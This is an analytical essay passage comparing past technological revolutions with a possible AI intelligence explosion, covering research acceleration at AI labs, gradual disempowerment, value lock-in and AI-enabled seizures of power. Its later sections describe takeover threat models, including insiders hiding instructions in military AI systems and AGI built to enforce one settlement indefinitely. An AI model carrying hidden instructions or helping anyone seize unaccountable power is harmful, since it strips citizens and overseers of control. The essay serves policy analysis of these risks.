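A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Its broad effects take time to appear because each industry has to reorganize first. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the British economy gained little from steam power until after 1830. The industries that adopted steam early were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

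The military effects can be just as indirect. Cheap electricity mattered to air forces partly because smelting aluminium for aircraft takes a lot of power. A country with the same generators but no smelters or aircraft factories would have gained much less.

Part of a long settlement lag may therefore pass before there is any conflict to settle. For printing, the first 37 years of the lag passed before Luther wrote his theses. A narrower technology can cause trouble sooner. The short lags for radio may be due as much to interference between stations as to the speed of modern government.

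### Electricity and the missing cases

Most of the technologies in the table of lags were included because historians had already connected them with a political conflict. By contrast, it is hard to name a country that changed its form of government or its voting rules because of electricity, even though electricity changed factories, cities and housework at least as much as radio did. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, and by 1930 about two thirds of American homes had electricity.

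Governments responded to electricity mainly with regulation. The British Parliament passed a law on electric lighting in 1882, and American states began to set up commissions to regulate power companies in 1907. The main disputes were over prices and public ownership. Lenin made electrification a central aim of Soviet policy in 1920, after the revolution. Electricity may also have had political effects through radio and modern factories, which it made possible. Even so, a technology can transform an economy without opening a critical juncture over the constitution.

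Many technologies have probably spread without a major political conflict following. Fink and colleagues' list of 31 technologies includes tractors, fertilizer, synthetic fibres and kidney transplants. They chose technologies that had spread widely and left good records, regardless of political effects. A better test of whether technologies trigger political change would start from a list like this one, then check how often a major conflict followed and how long it lasted.

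How historians choose cases could also create a false trend. They remember old technologies mainly for major struggles such as the Reformation, while the recent cases include ordinary disputes over licences and liability. Many minor disputes of the sixteenth century may have ended within a few years and left little trace. Including them in the table would lower the median settlement time for the earlier period.

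Institutions may have settled faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but these cases are too few and too different to establish this. They give even less reason to expect the lag to keep shrinking. The American dispute over liability for online posts has already lasted more than twice as long as the one over how to organize radio.

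## The case that an intelligence explosion would open a political window

If institutions settle technological conflicts no faster than they used to, a sudden acceleration in invention would leave them further behind. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect such an acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Governments would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

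### From faster research to a century in a decade

The argument starts from the growth of the world's research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many equally capable models each year as the year before.

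AI's contribution can grow this fast for some time without much visible effect because it starts small, for example at 0.1 units of research effort compared with 100 from humans.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | |
| 1 | 104 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 108 | 62.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 112 | 1,562.5 | Almost tenfold |

*Worked example using MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates.*

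A government that tracked only the total amount of research would notice little change in the first year, but by the end of the third year, AI would be doing most of the research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within the next two decades. Growth might then slow. In their conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity stops training runs from getting bigger, and other improvements slow by about 30 percent. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up improvements in its own software, and growth stays at 25-fold a year. They give this feedback loop a roughly even chance of producing accelerating progress. The loop can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, many times in a row.

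Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and get in one another's way when many work at once. Using a standard growth model, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments, drug trials and equipment that AI cannot easily speed up. In their conservative scenario, the increase in research effort is about 1,000 times the higher figure.

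The allowance for physical limits is a guess, so the margin is less reassuring than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that only average progress matters, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for slower fields. They may be right about the average, but a century of progress in mathematics would probably disturb governments less than a century of progress in weapons.

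According to this argument, an intelligence explosion might require governments to limit new weapons of mass destruction, stop whoever controls the best AI from seizing power, decide whether digital beings have rights, and divide up resources in space. Each of these decisions could be a critical juncture for a different institution. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could help with some of them but that others would come too early. An agreement to share power, for example, may be possible only before anyone knows who will have it.

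### Human deliberation at the old speed

To show what the acceleration would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union form in less than eight months. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote of the real crisis that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

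If people also thought and talked ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people still need as long as before to understand a proposal, consult allies and change their minds, and many institutions still follow fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but people would still limit the speed of any decision they made themselves.

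Slow thinking explains only part of the delays in earlier cases. When Britain's first factory law failed, better advice would not have removed the mill owners' reasons to resist a stronger one. But faster technical change might bring accidents closer together, and accidents helped get several past laws through their final stages.

### How much change would pass during a lag

If technology advances ten times faster and institutions do not speed up, each year of delay allows ten years' worth of technical change. The United States took 12 years to settle the rules for radio, and Britain took about 60 years to settle working hours in textile mills.

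| Settlement lag | At the old pace | Ten times faster throughout | Ten times faster for ten years, then the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 12 years' worth | 120 years' worth | 102 years' worth |
| 60 years | 60 years' worth | 600 years' worth | 150 years' worth |

*Technical change during a settlement lag, in years of progress at the old pace.*

The last column is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, since they predict a century of change in a decade rather than a permanent tenfold speed-up. In that scenario, if the acceleration had begun in 1922, the country would already have had the technology of 2024 when Congress settled the rules for radio stations in 1934. To keep the amount of technical change during each dispute the same as it actually was, governments would have to settle the shorter one in about 14 months and the longer one in six years. A first response that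 took two years, the median for technologies since 1900, would arrive after 20 years' worth of change.

These figures assume that people start using new inventions as soon as researchers produce them. If people kept adopting inventions at the old pace, the conflicts would start later and the gap would be smaller.

### Reasons to expect gradual change

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, uses cases such as electricity and the digital computer to argue that general-purpose technologies have usually transformed economies, armies and politics, but slowly. Obstacles delayed their effects, which reached different parts of society at different times. Garfinkel thinks AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, so its effects might also come gradually.

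Garfinkel allows for one exception. If AI eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, the closest parallels would be the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Firms that adopted earlier machines had to train workers and reorganize their jobs, which took time. AI that could do almost everything itself might avoid some of that delay. But these parallels are a better guide to the depth of the change than to its speed, since farming spread over thousands of years and Britain took generations to industrialize.

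In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) finds no true break with the past in seven upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet, because societies eventually absorbed each one into new norms and institutions. That process can be slow and violent, however. In the Holy Roman Empire, a religious settlement came 168 years after the spread of printing, and only after the Thirty Years' War.

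The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the phrase does not imply that AI is unimportant. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

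Their prediction depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Faster invention does not necessarily speed up innovation or diffusion. Narayanan, in World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a big gap between models and products, because testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

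Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which clears up common misunderstandings, announces a book for 2027, and compares their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In February 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and other researchers proposed that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that completes nine tasks in ten but fails unpredictably may be less useful to a bank than one that completes eight and flags the other two.

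Simple uses of AI can spread quickly. ChatGPT, for example, had users in almost every country within days. Jotwell's reviewer reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that diffusion is still a distant goal, which is too strong for simple uses but more plausible for those that require a firm or a ministry to reorganize its work. Much of the delay in adopting steam and electricity came from that kind of reorganization.

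The objection that technologies spread slowly is weaker when a technology needs few users to have political effects. Only one army used the atomic bomb, and governments began negotiating over it within months. AI companies can also use their own models for research without persuading outside customers, and an intelligence explosion could begin this way.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether this is already happening at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Over 11 weeks ending in late October 2026, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with as much progress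 on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Progress on tasks with clear answers may also overstate progress on messier work.

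METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this figure properly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

A doubling does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the speed-up at Anthropic is in addition to the earlier one, but it too could have causes other than AI improving AI.

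Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who took no part in the assessment, thinks the finding implies a far larger effect on researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better methods. If overall progress doubled while training runs grew at their usual rate, methods must have improved roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra puts the present increase in labour at perhaps ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

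Cotra warns that the process could compound, since better models would speed up researchers further. Her simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, which would give governments less time than Britain took to decide how to organize radio.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but experiments are a separate use. In the model Tadepalli borrows, progress in methods is proportional to:

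labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress. With no extra computing power, labour would have to increase about 3.5-fold to have the same effect. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. If so, AI progress depends more on computing power, a physical resource that governments could restrict, and would be less likely to accelerate out of control within months.

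Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes in which AI did at least about three quarters of the work rose from 44 to 91 percent between April and September. Yet about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

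In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the remarks. They do not necessarily contradict the October report, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more help from AI just to keep its old pace. The situation may also have changed since that report, as Kavukcuoglu spoke after the lab had released four models in five weeks. And a company's chief has reason to make its progress sound impressive.

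AI is clearly doing a growing share of AI research. There is reasonably good evidence that it has already sped up overall progress at Anthropic, but no evidence that it has done so at Google. Makrehchi treats systems substantially improving their own training without human oversight as a sign of a real break, and neither company has reached that point. Chan and Huamani report that METR's researchers thought AI could not yet do much of the central work of training a model without human help, though Anthropic's staff described signs that this might soon change.

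Even if all technology advanced twice as fast, which is far short of a tenfold speedup, only 24 years' worth of change would occur during a 12-year lag. METR measured only one company's progress on AI benchmarks.

### Whether a window is already opening

Expectations of faster progress can affect politics before the progress itself does. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company either observes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress or expects it to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but that the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress, and Cotra read METR's findings as showing that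 it already had. The company amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

Governments have acted too. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its first bans, on uses such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. If wide use of generative AI began in 2023, the first response took about two years. The EU could move this quickly partly because the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to an existing bill. The Act is not a settlement, since the Commission itself proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk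 systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

The United States changed course more abruptly. Donald Trump's administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order in June had also called for companies to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

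The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

| Measure | Binding? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in stages from February 2025 | First response |
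| US order to withdraw two Anthropic models | Yes, for 19 days | First response |
| US arrangements for new releases | Not on paper | Proposal, unless companies cannot refuse |
| Manchester Compact | No | Proposal |

*Government action on advanced AI by early December 2026.*

The withdrawal order is a borderline case, because it applied an existing power to one company and created no general rule. The British Post Office had likewise licensed radio under powers it already held. The American government's willingness to use an existing power against a leading company suggests that the political limits on regulating AI have loosened, but it does not show that institutions have become easier to change.

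A window may therefore be opening over the single question of who decides when companies may release advanced models. These measures are not evidence that voting systems, courts or forms of government have become easier to change. No one can yet call the period a critical juncture, because that depends on whether the choices last.

The Manchester Compact is at roughly the stage international atomic control had reached in late 1945, when governments had called for a UN commission but not yet created it. The compact would count as a first response only if its member governments accepted binding rules or set up a body to carry them out.

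## Where the comparison with earlier technologies breaks down

In every earlier technological revolution, governments needed large numbers of people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. The people who made a political settlement also eventually died, and their successors could change it. AI might end both conditions, in which case the past would be a poor guide to who could bargain over new institutions and how long those institutions would last.

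### Governments that need fewer people

British workers gained the vote partly because factories and armies needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments still respond to citizens both because citizens vote and because governments rely on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles, citizens could keep their votes but lose the influence that comes from being needed. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, if firms and governments keep replacing people wherever AI is cheaper or better. Those that refuse may fall behind.

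In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called a similar problem the "intelligence curse". They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to develop worse than others. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to educate its people, and Drago and Laine expect the same of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A steep rise in that share would be an early sign of the curse.

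Industrial machines mostly replaced manual work, and displaced workers could move to jobs that required more thought. AI that does the thinking might leave displaced workers no better jobs to move to. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) writes that elites who no longer needed other people's skills would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

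Carvalho's examples include the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who lost their role to conscripted peasants with modern rifles after the Meiji Restoration. The government ended the samurai's stipends in 1876 and defeated their last major revolt the next year. But the army then depended on ordinary men, who gained some of the leverage the samurai had lost. Fully automated armies and factories could take leverage away from nearly everyone except those who control them.

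Oil states show that this incentive is real but does not determine the outcome. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea the figure was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. That would also remove the motive that, according to Acemoglu and Robinson, led elites to extend the vote.

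### Ownership, votes and law

People might still have income even if they lose their wages to AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that people own the world's land and companies and would continue to own them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies may push those wages down, and governments could tax what remains at more than 50 percent.

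Davidson therefore expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to gain most of the power. He roughly guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. This is a good objection to the idea that nobody would remain in control, but on his view people who own nothing would still have little power.

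Ownership also needs courts and police to enforce it, and governments have often seized property. Ordinary savers might hold shares in the wrong companies if the economy changed very fast. The government could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for nearly everything as the state stopped depending on them.

The right to vote does not legally depend on having a job, and politicians compete for the support of retired people. A majority could vote to share out the income from AI, as long as officials and soldiers respected elections. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put its oil income into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In 2019, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

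Norway's institutions were in place before the money arrived. *Position* (2026) similarly urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Davidson sees less urgency, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. But that depends on people keeping their influence in the meantime, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would shrink each year.

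### AI as an administrator

Railways helped the US government supervise distant officials, but the officials still did the work. They could steal, warn a school that the inspector was coming, or refuse an order. An AI system could assess taxes, read every report and choose whom the police should question. A government could then open as many offices as its computers could run, and it would need the consent of far fewer people to act.

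Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through twenty officials, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. It will get through about 12 percent of the time. If copies of a single AI model do all twenty jobs, they will probably make the same decision, so the order gets through about 90 percent of the time. But if the developer has reliably trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, the order never gets through. An AI administration could therefore be much easier or much harder to abuse than a human one, depending on who can change its instructions.

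Papen's government centralized Germany's radio stations for its own use, and Hitler inherited them. A government that automates its tax offices and police would likewise leave those systems to whoever governs next.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. In time, officials might treat human judgment as inefficient or a security risk. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI is well aligned, meaning it reliably pursues the goals people intend. Davidson's reasons are that people are often selfish and badly informed, and that each citizen could have an AI that represented their political interests. They disagree largely about whose goals the government's AI would follow when citizens and officials want different things.

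### Whether AI could speed up lawmaking

If AI also made governments faster, the gap between technical and institutional change might not grow as much. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, in which 88 percent of parliaments report that they already use AI. Staff and members often use tools that their parliament has not approved.

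AI could help most where a shortage of expert staff holds up new laws. Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters, but many existing Caribbean laws are not readily available online for an AI to consult. US congressional staff have been writing bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports complaints from Congress's lawyers that correcting these bills takes longer than drafting them. Better models may solve that problem, but drafting is only part of the work. If a law takes six months to draft and eighteen months to negotiate, drafting it ten times faster shortens the process from 24 months to 18.6.

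AI can help a legislature gather and compare knowledge, but the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni distinguishes this from the judgment of elected bodies (article presented in Legal Theory Blog, *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance*, 2026). Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, similarly told members that AI could help with amendments but that they must remain personally responsible for every decision (Kitson, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, 2026).

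If legislatures keep to this rule, AI will speed up preparation more than agreement. Faster preparation could still matter, since several past laws passed quickly after a disaster because someone had already written them. AI might also make some new agreements possible. In 1946 the Soviet Union feared that nuclear inspectors would learn where its factories and airfields were. An AI inspector could in principle search a site, report only whether it had found a violation, and then be erased. But both sides would first have to trust the inspector, and that might be as hard to arrange as the agreement itself.

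### Settlements that outlast their makers

Past settlements weakened when their makers died, successors reinterpreted the rules, or outsiders overthrew them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work, could remove these sources of change. They call a feature of society locked in if its long-run future was notably uncertain before some moment and much less so afterwards.

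In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research organization, MacAskill illustrates their argument with a dominant power that wants its constitution to last for ever. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
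3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Restart the original version from time to time to check that the working versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. As a further safeguard, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having many AI systems with slightly different experience vote on hard questions. If each of nine systems has an independent 5 percent chance of having drifted from the original goal, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 1 in 30,000. But if the systems share a flaw in their reasoning, all nine may make the same mistake, which voting will not reveal.

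Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it. They argue only that this is possible, not that it is likely or that people would choose it. The argument also assumes that someone learns to align AGI reliably, which nobody can do yet.

AI might let rulers govern beyond their natural lifespans. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then staffing the government, the police and the army with copies. Even without such copies, rulers could design future AI citizens to approve of the regime. One common test of a political settlement is whether it survives for a generation. That test would mean little if the same people governed permanently or chose what the next generation believed.

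### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure their power for the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure it for another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Even if each period is twice as long as the last, the government may still fall eventually. To stay in power indefinitely, it also has to keep reducing its risk of falling in each period.

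| Years since the start | 10% risk in every ten years | 10% risk in each doubling period | Risk starts at 10% and halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 | Almost 0% | 35% | 81% |

*Worked example of the chance that a government is still in power, using MacAskill's periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on.*

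The second column resembles ordinary politics, in which a government is as vulnerable in its third century as in its first. In the third column, the government will probably fall at some point, but it has a better than even chance of lasting more than three centuries. It has a good chance of lasting forever only in the last column. These percentages are illustrations, and no government has ever shown that it can repeatedly halve its risk.

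MacAskill suggests the process may already be under way. The American constitution has preserved some of its framers' liberal values for more than two centuries. Those values might survive vastly longer if the United States led in superintelligence and built them into AI-run institutions.

### Hanson's objections and the problem of rivals

The economist Robin Hanson criticized an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He first objects that living forever does not keep anyone's values the same. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but it "consistently rots" and its values often change.

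An institution run by AGI could restart an original copy to check whether its values had changed, whereas cities and firms cannot bring back their founders. This is only a partial answer, because an AGI has to learn about a changing world in order to govern it, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that learning might alter its values. They suggest that, in the extreme, an institution could stop any line of thought that might change its goals, or even halt technical progress. That would be safe only for an institution without rivals. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearm production for generations, but their government could not hold out once Perry's ships arrived.

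Hanson also doubts that anyone would be without rivals, since many immortal beings could compete with one another indefinitely. The only route to a single dominant power that he finds remotely adequate is "foom", in which one AI improves so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he considers this unlikely. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes very fast improvement easier to imagine, but it does not show that one developer would leave all the others behind. Hanson adds that aliens might arrive in roughly a billion years, which matters for a claim about eternity but hardly for politics, where a settlement of even ten thousand years would be unprecedented.

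As a remedy, MacAskill's book favours a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, with institutions that limit competition between countries and value systems in the meantime. Hanson's most useful objection is that a central power strong enough to limit that competition could itself lock in its values. The same worry applies to any world body with the power to shut down dangerous AI projects.

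Lock-in might be possible without a single world power. MacAskill suggests that defence could become much easier than attack, so that each country could keep what it had. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, but new weapons always ended it, so this route probably requires an end to surprising new technologies. Alternatively, two countries could sign a treaty and build their military AI to obey it. Each would have to verify the other's systems, which requires understanding how AI models work far better than researchers do today.

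Rivals may also refuse to wait for a settlement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, China might use force to stop it while it still could. Competition would then prevent lock-in by one country, but it would also cause a war.

### A contest or a seizure of power

An opening for political change usually leads to a contest, which takes time to organize. Britain's Reform League formed in 1865 and Parliament widened the vote two years later, but that quick campaign followed decades of agitation. If technological progress sped up tenfold, even two years would bring about as much of it as twenty years did before.

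In that time the leading country or company might get far ahead. If AI research effort grows fivefold a year, a developer six months behind has less than half the leader's effort. If it grows 25-fold a year, that developer has a fifth. At a steady rate of growth this ratio stays the same, so the leader's relative advantage increases only if growth keeps accelerating or the leader can slow its rivals down. MacAskill expects growth to accelerate during an intelligence explosion, and so expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest.

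The leader might then simply take power. Most coups need many soldiers to obey or stand aside. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how an automated army could make this unnecessary:

- Insiders at the company that builds the army could hide instructions in its AI systems.
- A foreign enemy could take control through a cyberattack.
- An elected leader could use the army to stay in office.
- A group outside government might even build a new force from scratch.

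Even Hitler needed police, officials and party members to carry out his orders. A ruler with machines that reliably obeyed him would need far fewer accomplices and have less reason to make concessions.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing a slide towards disaster with almost no organized opposition, and doubts that people would stay passive long enough for it to happen. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing riots. AI could divide society into people whose jobs depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. The displaced would include many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier machine-breakers.

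Jedlička also argues that people may react to the expectation of advanced AI before it arrives, and calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". Small signs of it have already appeared. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI, and a few activists have gone on hunger strike against AI development. Jedlička accepts that protests are not yet large enough to stop the spread of AI.

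An early contest over institutions is plausible, since governments have begun to act on forecasts as well as present harms. But protest does not guarantee influence. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and the Swing rioters gained no votes for themselves in 1832. The best time for people to bargain would be while employers and armies still need them. Very fast progress makes a seizure of power more likely because it shortens that time and may widen the leading developer's advantage. A contest over institutions is more likely if progress is slower and several developers have similar capabilities.

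Either outcome could be a critical juncture, but after a seizure the result would depend mainly on who was ahead at the time. In earlier junctures it depended on parties, assemblies and popular movements.

### Which historical lessons still apply

Existing institutions will probably still shape what follows a new technology. Norway and Equatorial Guinea used their oil money very differently, and countries may differ as much in how they use AI. The German lesson about radio matters more with AI, because an automated police force would be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a radio station. Rules will still need someone to enforce them. A law against secret instructions in military AI would achieve as little as Britain's factory act of 1802 if inspectors couldn't find the instructions.

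Other lessons depend on conditions that AI might remove. The delays before past political settlements are a useful guide only if contenders have time to organize and some means of forcing a compromise. The link between unrest and concessions depends on rulers being unable to suppress a revolt easily. Both lessons become less reliable as AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials, but they remain useful as long as governments still depend on people.

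The greatest loss may be the chance to correct mistakes, because AI might be able to enforce the first settlement indefinitely. In the past, Parliament replaced the weak factory act of 1802 with a better one in 1833, and the Peace of Westphalia repaired some of the faults of the Peace of Augsburg after 93 years.
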